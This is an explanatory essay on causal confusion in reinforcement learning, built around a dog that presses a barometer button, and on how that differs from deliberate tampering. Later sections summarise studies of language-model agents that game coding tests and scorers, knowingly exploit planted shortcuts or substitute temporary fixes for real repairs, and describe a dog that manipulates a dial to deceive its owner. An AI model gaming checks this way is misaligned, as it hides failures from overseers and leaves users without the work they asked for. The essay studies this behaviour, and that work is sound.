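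A little practice would correct the error, but this isn't possible for a dog that has only the record. If the dog adds the full returns from its own presses to the owner's, the coat looks better on average once about 4% of all the presses are the dog's. Bareinboim and colleagues treat learning first from records and then from experiments as a separate task that needs methods robust to confounding.

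### When a correlation is enough

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) ask when a learner can infer an action's effect from ordinary conditional probabilities. They distinguish *online* learning, in which the agent acts in the environment and learns from the results, from *offline* learning, in which it has only a fixed set of records, often of someone else's behaviour.

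Their argument starts from the order of events. A reward comes after an action, so it can't have caused the action. If the two are correlated for some reason other than the action's effect, they must have a common cause that the learner hasn't taken into account. An online learner chose its own actions on the basis of its own observations, so it has access to everything that influenced the choice. No hidden common cause remains, and

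P(reward | observation, action) = P(reward | observation, do(action))

Schulte and Poupart call the key condition *observation-equivalence*. It holds when the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned use the same observations. The learner can then observe every direct cause of the recorded actions, a condition they call *action sufficiency*. Cutting the arrows into an action in the causal graph then does not change what the learner would predict from that action.

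The condition covers more than online learning. A replay buffer satisfies it, because the agent's earlier policies used the same observations as its current one. Records from a fully observed environment also satisfy it. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning from games between human masters, which met the condition because both players and the program could see the whole board. According to Schulte and Poupart's analysis, problems arise when a learner uses offline records of a different policy in a partially observed environment. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that agents are especially prone to spurious correlations in offline learning and under partial observation.

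Schulte and Poupart adapt a driving example from Zhang and colleagues. A driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front. A program learns to drive from a drone's recording, which shows the cars' positions but not their tail lights. The tail light affects both the driver's braking and the risk of an accident, so it confounds the data. Braking might look dangerous, for instance, because the driver braked mostly when the car ahead was already slowing down. The program also can't copy the driver's rule of braking at a tail light, because the lights aren't in its data. Neither problem would arise if the program drove the car itself and could detect the lights.

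They work out the numbers for a simpler case from sport. Half of all players and half of all goalkeepers are healthy. A player shoots only if healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper isn't healthy. An injured player would never score. The coach can see where players are but not whether they are healthy.

Half of the shots that the coach sees from close range go in. If the coach ordered players at close range to shoot regardless of their health, only a quarter would go in. For players who know their own health, the observed rate and the effect of choosing to shoot are the same, at one half. The owner's presses can be set beside the shots, with sun counting as success:

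| | Shot from close to the goal | Press at a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when the player or owner chose to act | 50% | 70% |
| Success rate if someone without their knowledge decides | 25% | 34% |
| Success rate if they had acted when they chose not to | 0% | 30% |

The last row is so low because choosing not to act is also informative. A player who doesn't shoot from close range must be injured, and an owner who leaves a low reading alone must have seen low pressure.

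The coach's error also affects longer plans. Schulte and Poupart consider a team that, when it is near the goal and doesn't shoot, keeps the ball there half the time. They evaluate a policy of shooting half the time from that position. Using the observed success rate gives the policy a value of one third of a goal, but the correct value is one sixth.

Adding the pressure to the owner's records wouldn't entirely solve the dog's problem. To find the chance of sun after pressing at any low reading, the dog would average over the two levels of pressure:

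0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × P(sun | press, low pressure)

The dog can't get the last probability from the record, because the owner never pressed the button when the pressure was low. It could instead use the 30% chance of sun after low pressure when the owner didn't press, which gives the correct total of 34%. But it could do this only if it already knew that pressing doesn't affect the weather.

### Why the online dog still goes wrong

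Schulte and Poupart's result concerns a different quantity from the one DQN estimates, so their argument doesn't rule out what DQN did, even though Ashton's dogs learned online.

Given the dog's observation, no hidden factor influenced both its press and the later weather, so the chance of sun given one of its own presses equals the chance of sun if it were made to press. Schulte and Poupart's argument guarantees that these probabilities match, but not that a learning algorithm will use the right probability.

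Their formula assigns a value to the current observation together with a belief state, which accounts for the last action, so it gives the walk after a press its true value of 0. DQN has no belief state and treats the reading as a complete state, which is a different error from overlooking a confounder.

The two faults also need different remedies. Remembering the last action would help Ashton's dog, but the owner's record would still show 70% sun after a press. The owner's dog would soon discover its mistake if it pressed for itself and counted the full returns, whereas practice alone didn't help Ashton's DQN dogs.

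Researchers disagree about whether decision problems with unobserved confounders are separate from partially observed ones. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* cites Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) for the view that they are quite separate, while Schulte and Poupart describe confounded problems as a type of partially observed problem. Under either classification, fixing one fault may not fix the other.

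### An agent misled by its own records

An agent's own experience can mislead it in the same way as the owner's record if the agent uses an observation to choose an action but leaves that observation out when it learns. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show this in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* with an example they call FuzzyBear.

An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with a 50% chance. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. A sensible agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 on average.

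Now suppose the agent learns a model of its environment to plan with. Predicting everything it will see can be expensive, so the model predicts only the reward from the planned sequence of actions, such as "visit the forest, then hug". Rezende and colleagues call this a *partial model*. In the agent's experience almost every hug went to a teddy, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for that plan. An agent that committed itself to hugging before it knew which bear it would meet would earn only

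0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

The error changes the agent's choice if the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying at home is best, since even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5. But the model predicts a higher reward for the forest when more than about 73% of the recorded hugs went to teddies.

Like the pressure in the owner's record, the type of bear influenced both the choice and the reward, and the learner lacks it. The only difference is that the agent saw the type of bear at the time. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, the agent learns online but its model isn't action-sufficient, so the guarantee fails. Learning online therefore gives no protection unless the learner also keeps the observations on which it acted.

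This error grows as the agent improves. An agent that hugged at random would meet teddies and grizzlies equally often, and its model would correctly predict 0.25. Rezende and colleagues compared 500 randomly generated policies and found that the model became unrealistically optimistic as the behaviour improved. In their medical example, a model learns that leaving hospital makes patients healthier, because doctors discharge the ones who have recovered.

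Further experiments tested models that learned from data. With a simple planning method that searches possible actions and outcomes, the agent with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest over staying at home. Agents with the other models solved the task. In a small version of Pac-Man, agents that planned with the uncorrected model collected visibly less reward.

Another test used a three-dimensional maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right. Researchers trained a model on the behavior of an agent that was still learning to find the food. The uncorrected model generated imaginary walks that ended at food too often, as though turning a certain way brought food to that side. A corrected model's walks ended at food about half the time, as they should. The uncorrected model's error resembles mistaken pressing, although the maze has no indicator whose reading could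 be forced.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

A program can also make this mistake when it acts, even if it has learned a perfectly accurate description of someone else's behaviour. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the result *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. They study sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are sequence models whose items are words or parts of words.

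In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't show where the prize is before the expert chooses. If the expert chooses box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

Suppose the model then has to choose a box itself by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the true probability is still one half. The same error would occur if it picked box 2.

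Writing θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice, the mistaken update is

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how an expert who knows θ would choose, so it doesn't apply to a choice the model made without access to θ. Treating the choice as an intervention removes that factor and leaves P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), so the model gets no information about the prize until it opens the box.

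The barometer owner's record provides an example of this. The owner presses at 10% of low readings, the ones at which the pressure is really high. A sequence model that imitated the owner from the dial alone would press at a random 10% of low readings. If it then treated its own press as the owner's, it would assign high pressure a probability of 100% and predict a 70% chance of sun. But its press would not be evidence of high pressure, so the true chance of sun would be 34%.

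Ortega and colleagues regard self-delusion as unrelated to the problem of learning from confounded observations. The two errors seem to enter at different stages. The owner's dog computes a wrong value from its records, while the model in the box example describes the expert correctly but goes wrong when it treats its own actions as the expert's. Both errors require an actor who knew something the learner doesn't.

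Feedback from the world doesn't always undo the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows the best arm and picks it 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

When the imitator picks an arm and wins nothing, the loss alone should divide the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other, by three. But if the imitator counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The combined effect is

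6 × ⅓ = 2

Every loss makes the imitator twice as confident in the arm that has just lost. In one of three simulated runs, it chose the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. It also settled on a bad arm in another run, and found the good one in the third. In three further runs, the imitator treated past choices as interventions. It tried more arms at first and then mostly chose the best. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the first imitator could get stuck.

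Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this mistake because it learns only what follows from the agent's actions and doesn't treat the actions themselves as random events to explain. The risk is greater for a program that predicts both actions and observations as parts of one sequence.

For a language model, the words it writes are its actions and the user's words are observations. People who wrote the training text often knew facts that the text doesn't state, so a confident sentence in that text is evidence that its writer had grounds for it, but a sentence the model has just made up is not. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, is told that the menu has tacos instead, and later repeats its first answer because it has treated its own sentence as evidence.

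They expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A detailed prompt may reveal this much to a language model. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more of them.

A program can't in general learn to avoid self-delusion from records of experts, however many it has. To learn how an expert would continue after the program's own choice, it needs a record that continues from that choice with the same hidden facts. If the recorded expert chose differently, the record is no use beyond that point. A record that does begin with the program's choice may come from an occasion when the prize was elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues call learning from such records alone an open problem and say it requires assumptions about what the experts knew.

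### Causal learning by language-model agents

Recent experiments have tested whether language models can work out causes, either by acting or by judging cases that the researchers describe. Most of the interactive experiments use a *blicket detector*, a device from developmental psychology that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and which rule the device follows. The rule is either disjunctive, meaning any one blicket switches the device on, or conjunctive, meaning it takes two or more together.

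*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model agents reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled systematically with conjunctive ones. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that this pattern resembles the bias of human adults more than the open-minded exploration of young children. Its review of earlier work also reports that deep reinforcement-learning agents could learn the causal structures they encountered in training but couldn't generalise to new ones.

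This bias isn't an obvious reason to expect an agent to mistakenly press the button. A barometer with a button follows a roughly disjunctive rule, since either high pressure or a press will make it read high. An agent that favours such rules should find this one fairly easy to learn, but it would still have to learn that the two causes of a high reading mean different things for the weather.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a text-based version of the task with an invented device, the Nexiom detector. It compares people with six language models: gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, deepseek-reasoner and deepseek-chat. Each model played 48 rounds, 24 with each type of rule, and could in principle take the same actions as the human players. The researchers scored whether players identified the right objects and the right rule. Because the players choose their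 own tests, this is online learning in Schulte and Poupart's sense, and the study provides little evidence about learning from someone else's records.

Experiments on *collider* graphs resemble the barometer case more closely. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, such as the barometer reading, which depends on both air pressure and the dog's press. When the effect is known to have occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, an inference called *explaining away*. A dog makes this inference if it remembers pressing and so treats a high reading as weaker evidence of high pressure.

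Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to people and four language models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* GPT-4o and Claude showed explaining away, but Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 didn't. All of them departed from the assumption that the two causes were independent, Claude the least.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 kinds of judgement. Most of the models followed rules more strictly than people did, and most didn't show the human tendency to explain away too weakly. People seemed to allow for factors that the problem hadn't mentioned. That habit counts as a bias in these tests, where the causal graph is complete, but it would help when reading the owner's record, where the crucial factor is missing.

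These results are mildly encouraging, but in the collider problems the models are given the causal graph and only have to estimate a probability. Ashton's dogs had to discover the graph and act on it. A model could explain away correctly when asked and still follow a policy that doesn't account for its own press.

None of these experiments reports a language-model agent manipulating an indicator in the mistaken belief that this would change the hidden state, and no other published experiment appears to show it. But these experiments weren't designed to test for this mistake, so they don't show that such agents avoid it. A direct test would need an indicator, a hidden state that affects the reward, and an action that sets the indicator's reading. It should also use an invented device instead of a barometer, because a language model could rely on the many texts that explain what barometers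 do.

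## Mistaken pressing, deliberate tampering and effective control

Evaluators have often caught language models making software tests pass without doing the work the tests were supposed to check. This outwardly resembles Ashton's dogs pressing the buttons on their barometers, but the dogs lost reward every time they pressed. An agent that gains from a false reading can produce one without being mistaken about anything.

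These cases differ in whether setting the reading changes the hidden state and in whether the agent's reward depends on the reading or on the state.

| | Reward depends on the state | Reward depends on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the reading changes the state | Effective control | Effective control |
| Setting the reading leaves the state unchanged | Mistaken pressing, if a wrong estimate makes the agent favour it | Tampering |

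A thermostat can illustrate all three. Its dial shows roughly how warm the room is, and turning it up starts the boiler, which warms the room. This is *effective control*, which means changing a state by setting its indicator. Pressing the barometer's button would also be effective control in the imaginary house where the needle controls the weather.

If someone warms a thermostat's thermometer with a hand, the reading rises but the room stays cold. A tenant who does this to heat the room wrongly believes that raising the reading will warm it. A caretaker who does it because their bonus depends on the reading is tampering, and may understand perfectly well how the heating works.

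*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues as a means to reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into reward, from tampering with that function's input. The caretaker's warm hand changes the input.

A tampering dog can behave exactly like a mistaken one. Suppose the owner rewards the dog by the dial instead of the weather, so that leaving without a coat earns 8 at a high reading and leaving with one earns 4 at a low reading. With a discount factor of 0.95 and independent pressure, the dog's choices at a low reading are worth

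- press, then leave without a coat: −1 + 0.95 × 8 = 6.60
- wait for a high reading: 5.33
- leave with a coat: 4.00

This dog should press when the reading is low and go out without a coat when it is high, as Ashton's DQN dogs did. Nobody could tell this dog from Ashton's by watching them.

Rewards can also depend partly on the reading and partly on the state. If the dial determines a share w of the dog's reward and the weather determines the rest, pressing earns the dog more reward than waiting when w is above about 0.75 and less when w is below that.

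### Two harder cases

Training can give an agent an aim that was never part of its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end.

A dog could likewise come to seek high readings for their own sake if they had always accompanied sunny walks in its training. If given a button, it will press it and lose reward, as a mistaken dog does. But its estimate of what the button does may be accurate, since the button does produce the high reading it seeks. This isn't mistaken pressing, because the problem is what the dog wants, and it isn't tampering either, because pressing loses reward.

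The other hard case involves an observer, such as the owner of a dog that enjoys walking in any weather. The owner opens the door only when the barometer reads high, so the dog presses it to change what the owner believes. This counts as tampering because the dog's reward depends on the reading through the owner's decision. It is also deception, and it works only while the owner trusts the dial. The caretaker doesn't need to fool anyone if an automatic system pays the bonus.

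### Goodhart's law and its causal form

Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several ways this happens. They imagine a regulator who pursues a goal using a metric that normally correlates with it.

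In the *regressional* form, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high values of the metric also selects for noise. It is sunny on 82% of days with a high barometer reading but on 90% of days with high pressure, because some high readings are errors. In the *extremal* form, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at extreme values, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. In the *causal* form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, and in the *adversarial* form, another agent with different goals breaks it.

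Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the definition that best fits the barometer. When the correlation between proxy and goal isn't causal, intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal form into three cases, in which the regulator sets the metric directly, sets something between the goal and the metric, or sets a cause they share. Ashton classes the dog barometer as direct manipulation of the metric.

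Suppose instead that a machine set the shared cause, keeping the air pressure permanently high. The dog would have a 90% chance of sun whatever the barometer read, and the occasional low reading would be an error. The reading would no longer correlate with the weather, yet the dog would be much better off. A broken correlation doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. The scores on two tests may then correlate less, but this doesn't imply a worse outcome overall.

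Their causal form also covers people who make no mistake. They point out that it requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding of the relationships, and one of their examples is a teacher who changes students' grades. In a footnote they add that this assumes the teacher is the regulator. If somebody else sets the goal and the teacher only responds to it, the case belongs with the cobra bounty, where paying for a metric gives people a reason to manipulate it.

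The difference between mistaken pressing and tampering is in that footnote. Ashton's dog is its own regulator, and by pressing it defeats its own goal. If the owner instead rewards the dog according to the dial, the owner is the regulator, and a dog that presses achieves its own goal but defeats the owner's.

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton claims that most of the relevant known AI failures were of another kind, in which a system learns to maximise the metric instead of the programmer's real goal. He calls this kind "Shared-Cause", a label he credits to Manheim and Garrabrant. The distinction is sound, but the label doesn't fit, because in their scheme intervening on a shared cause is itself a type of causal Goodhart. A system that maximises the metric it is rewarded for resembles the cobra breeders.

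He also says that, to his knowledge, AI research had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart effects in its failure cases. His one possible example is an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside its own learned model of the video game Doom. The agent sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game. This is closer to mistaken pressing than to tampering, because the agent lost real reward by being wrong about what its actions did. However, it had no indicator to set.

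Two years after Ashton's first preprint, researchers were using the term for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

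In the answer-length case, the reward model makes the dog's mistake by treating length, a correlate of quality, as if it were quality. The language model is rewarded for longer answers, so it is not mistaken in padding them. The case is therefore a causal Goodhart effect without mistaken pressing, though it is only a hypothetical illustration. The same work describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies but says that later ones might manage them.

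### Tests that separate the cases

One test is to make the hidden state visible. Ashton's DQN dogs never pressed when they could see the pressure, which suggests that the dogs trained without seeing it pressed because they lacked that information. A dog rewarded according to the dial would keep pressing, because the press is worth 6.60 to it whatever the pressure is. Ashton trained new dogs for the visible condition, so his result is about the training setup. It doesn't show what a dog already trained without seeing the pressure would do if shown it, and those dogs' networks had no input for the pressure.

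If a dog presses to mislead its owner, it is the owner who needs to see the pressure. The dog then has no reason to press, because the owner no longer relies on the dial.

Another test is to disconnect the button without telling the dog. A press then does nothing, so a dog that presses at low readings is in effect waiting for a genuine high reading. The table gives the average undiscounted reward for three dogs that all press at a low reading and leave without a coat at a high one:

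| What is true of the dog | Button works | Button disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| The weather determines its reward, and the needle doesn't affect the weather (mistaken pressing) | 2.06 | 4.12 |
| The dial determines its reward (tampering) | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| The weather determines its reward, and the needle controls the weather (effective control) | 4.62 | 4.12 |

The mistaken dog's reward doubles when its button stops working, though its behaviour stays the same. The other two dogs lose half a point. With persistent pressure, the mistaken dog's reward also rises, from 0.78 to 2.80. The experimenter has to take the measurement before the dog learns that the button no longer works.

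The right-hand column also shows the most reward each dog could get if it were never allowed to press the button. So comparing an agent's reward with and without pressing gives the same answer as disconnecting the button, as long as the agent has time to find its best alternative. Both comparisons use the reward the agent actually receives. Judged by the weather instead, the tampering dog would also score only 2.06, so its owner has reason to object.

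Neither comparison can identify a dog that seeks high readings for their own sake. If its training reward came from the weather, disconnecting the button would increase its reward, just as it does for the mistaken dog. To tell these two dogs apart, an experimenter has to find out what each is trying to achieve by pressing.

### What the designer intended and what the agent intends

"Unintended behaviour" usually means behaviour that the designer didn't want. In that sense mistaken pressing and tampering are equally unintended, since the designer wanted the dog to use the barometer as a forecast. "Intended" can also describe what the agent itself aims at, and the two cases differ in this second sense.

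*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention relative to an agent's own probabilities and utilities. An agent intends an action if it has at least one alternative and expects none to do better. By this definition, a DQN dog intends to press, because pressing has the highest stored value of its four actions.

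Intending an outcome is more complicated. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues develop this idea into a test. Fix the outcome at whatever the agent's chosen policy would have produced, and let the agent do something else. It intended the outcome if

expected reward of the chosen policy ≤ expected reward of some alternative with the outcome fixed

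A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that guaranteeing fewer outcomes would not have been enough to give the agent a reason to stop. For example, if the button clicks when the dog presses it, the click is a side effect, because guaranteeing the click would give the dog no reason to stop pressing.

With the numbers from the argument for pressing, a dog that trusts high readings whatever produced them values pressing at 3.86. If it could have the same 82% chance of sun without pressing, it would leave at once and expect 5.12, so it intends the sun. If the next reading were certain to be high, waiting would also be worth 3.86, so the dog intends the high reading too, as a means.

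For the dog rewarded by the dial, however, guaranteeing sunshine leaves all the values unchanged, so it doesn't intend the sun. Guaranteeing a high reading makes waiting worth 6.60, the same as pressing. Both dogs intend the high reading, but only the mistaken dog intends what its designer wanted.

Ashton later proposed requirements for a definition of intent that suits algorithms, and Ward and colleagues designed their definition to meet several of them. One requirement is that intent must not depend on success, so the mistaken dog intends sun even on days when it rains. Another is that intent must follow the agent's own beliefs about causes. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own causal model. A dog with the correct model of the barometer could hope for sun after a press but could not intend the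 press to bring it.

They also criticise the part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account that covers bringing about a specific outcome. It requires the outcome to be one of the best possible, so an agent can "intend" something it knows it can't influence. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether the dog intentionally causes a high reading depends on the occasion. When pressure is independent, half of its presses come just before a reading that would have been high anyway, and the dog doesn't intentionally cause those readings.

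We can't inspect a dog's causal model, so Ward and colleagues add a definition based on behaviour. An experimenter fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They interpret CoinRun this way. The agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was placed right in front of it, so the coin alone had not been its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

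In the barometer case, the experimenter would guarantee sunshine. A dog that presses to get sun should then stop, while one that presses to move the dial should continue. But a trained DQN dog that responds only to the reading would continue in either case, because it has no information about the guarantee. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that it had never wanted sun. After retraining in permanent sunshine, it should stop, since leaving at once would earn 8 and pressing first only 6.60.

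This problem affects mistaken pressing in general. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree when the agent maximises its expected reward under every possible intervention. An agent that presses by mistake does not maximise its expected reward even without an intervention, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The test is also harder to apply to language models, because the experimenter has to state the guarantee in the prompt, and stating it may change more than the outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But the researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it made GPT-4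 give more weight to avoiding harm.

### Does a table of values contain beliefs?

A simple Q-learning dog stores eight numbers, one for each of four actions at each of two readings. None of them stands for the pressure or the weather, so one can reasonably object that the dog can't have any beliefs about barometers, true or false. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI systems.

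Economists have answered a similar objection about people, whose beliefs they can't see either. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that if a person's ranking of possible interventions satisfies five axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some causal model. One axiom requires that setting a variable to its current value changes nothing, and another rules out circular causation.

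The central step is to compare do(Y = y) with do(Y = y, Z = z). If the person doesn't care whether the second change is added, they act as though setting Y already brings about Z = z. For the dog, the choice would be between pressing the button and pressing it with sunshine guaranteed. A dog certain that pressing brings sun would see no advantage in the guarantee.

The dog might also be indifferent because it doesn't care about the sun, so Halpern and Piermont need a stronger axiom to show that only one causal model fits the ranking. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) derives a unique causal graph from choices in a different framework. It too defines only what it means to act *as if* a relation were causal.

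These results require far more choices than Ashton's dogs had. Halpern and Piermont assume a complete ranking of interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the pressure is low, make it sunny". The dog ranks only four actions at two readings. Its preference for the button fits equally well with a model in which the needle changes the weather, a model in which the button raises the air pressure, or a correct model combined with a liking for high readings.

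Extra choices could distinguish these three models. If the needle jams, for example, pressing is still worthwhile only under the model in which the button raises the pressure. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern and colleagues rely on the 2024 theorem when they say that an agent's utilities and current beliefs can be worked out from its behaviour. This would not have been possible for Ashton's dogs with the tests he ran.

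The objection therefore holds against saying that the DQN dog literally believes the button brings sun. But the pressing can still be called a mistake, because an estimate can be wrong even in a system without beliefs. The stored value of pressing is an estimate of future reward, and it is too high in a DQN dog that presses at a low reading.

### Language models that exploit tests and scorers

Classifying language models in this way takes care because a model usually receives no reward during evaluation. The evaluator gives it a task and records a score. What the model's earlier training rewarded is often not public, so using the score as a stand-in for the reward requires assuming that training rewarded similar scores.

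Coding tests are the most common indicator in these studies. The test result is the reading, and whether the software does what the user asked for is the hidden state. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025. They gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass them all only by breaking a rule.

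An agent that has read the specification is in much the same position as a dog that can see the pressure. If it makes the tests pass without meeting the specification, tampering is a better explanation than a mistake about what passing the tests achieves. A more innocent explanation is also possible: the agent may have thought the tests described what the user wanted more accurately than the specification did.

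*Incident-Arena* (2026) checks whether agents have repaired a fault. Its evaluators used GPT-6-Astra to give each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.85 and above typically meant that the agent had devised a strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, for instance by deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting one. A temporary recovery is hard to place in the table of cases because the system does work for a while. It is effective control if the state that matters is "working now" and tampering if that state is "repaired".

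The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents raise their measured score by exploiting weaknesses in the task setup or the scoring. It distinguishes this from *evaluation awareness*, in which a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. The prompt doesn't mention evaluation or oversight, so the agents find the weaknesses while working on the task.

In all three evaluations the score depends on the reading, so exploiting the scorer counts as tampering. This agrees with Ashton's view that most known failures involve a system pursuing the metric it is rewarded for. But the evaluators were looking for systems that exploit scorers, so we can't conclude from their results that mistaken pressing is rare.

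*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) considers whether the models know what they are doing, using the example of a child who sometimes breaks the rules of a puzzle after hearing them explained. It argues that the models it tested cheat deliberately, and part of its evidence is that a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again. Repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a mistake. Ashton's DQN dogs, for example, pressed at one low reading after another and were mistaken each time.

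The same work has better evidence in the models' written reasoning. In some examples, models acknowledged a game's rules before breaking them and explicitly dismissed legitimate alternatives. A model that mistook the exploit for a proper solution would have no need to do either. But written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reached its decision, and a few examples don't establish how often this happens.

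*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides counts. Its researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified what the agents had written:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 42.7% |
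| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness, or wrote nothing usable | 52 | 7.6% |

The last three rows follow by subtraction from the published totals. Only the 113 runs in which the agent doubted its own method and submitted the result anyway are clear evidence against an honest mistake. An agent that presents a shortcut as a success may be knowingly cheating, or it may think it has found a good method. The headline figure, that 92.4% of these runs showed at least some awareness, includes runs counted for general remarks about overfitting that a careful and honest agent might also make.

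An agent that tampers knowingly has to distinguish what the scorer will accept from what is correct. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), judges separately score a model's reasoning for whether it assesses its solution against the real task, whether it predicts what the evaluator will accept, and whether it identifies a way to exploit the difference. In the environment studied, visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict the evaluator, as one would expect if they were tampering knowingly. Models with this ability didn't always hack, since safety behaviour could partly suppress hacking.

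Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (*Breaking Bad*, 2026) looked for a motive in the models' internal activity instead of in their writing. Using everyday stories that contained no cheating, they found a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, this activity increased over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in one of the three models, Qwen3.6-27B. This suggests that an internal record of failure contributes to Qwen's cheating, which would be odd if the model had mistaken its exploit for a real solution.

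Subtracting more of the pattern made the agent interpret failing tests as passing. An agent that misreads its test results this way has no reason to manipulate them. The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so a sense that the task is going badly can't fully explain cheating in that model.

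## Detecting and preventing the error

Ashton's dogs could not observe whether they had just pressed the button. A designer can provide this information by adding one bit to the observation, set to 1 if the last action was a press and 0 otherwise.

### Remembering the press

With this bit, "high, not pressed" and "high, just pressed" become different observations, and the dog stores a separate value for each. If pressure is independent from one period to the next, leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the second case the dog does better to ignore the dial and wait for a genuine high reading, which is worth 2.73 with a discount factor of 0.95. Pressing at a low reading is therefore worth

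−1 + 0.95 × 2.73 = 1.59

Waiting at a low reading is worth 2.73 and leaving with a coat is worth 1.84, so pressing now ranks below both. One-step updates estimate all these values correctly because the observation contains everything in the dog's history that matters for the walk.

One bit of memory is not quite enough when pressure tends to persist. Suppose the pressure has a 75% chance of staying the same, and ignore the window. The chance of sun on the walk is 34% after a low reading and one press, but 42% after a low reading and two presses, because the low reading is older. The dog sees "high, just pressed" in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to remember more or keep updating a probability that the pressure is high.

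Ashton suggests trying a recurrent network, which could learn what to remember. The designer should give it the dog's actions as well as its readings, because during random exploration a low reading followed by a high one looks the same whether the dog waited or pressed.

A fixed memory may still fail if the effects of an action last longer than the history it holds. For example, suppose a press jams the needle at "high" for the rest of the episode. A dog that remembers only its last action can press, wait one period and then see a high reading marked "not pressed". If nearly all its other readings with that mark are genuine, one-step updates value the press at

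−1 + 0.95 × (−1 + 0.95 × 5.12) = 2.67

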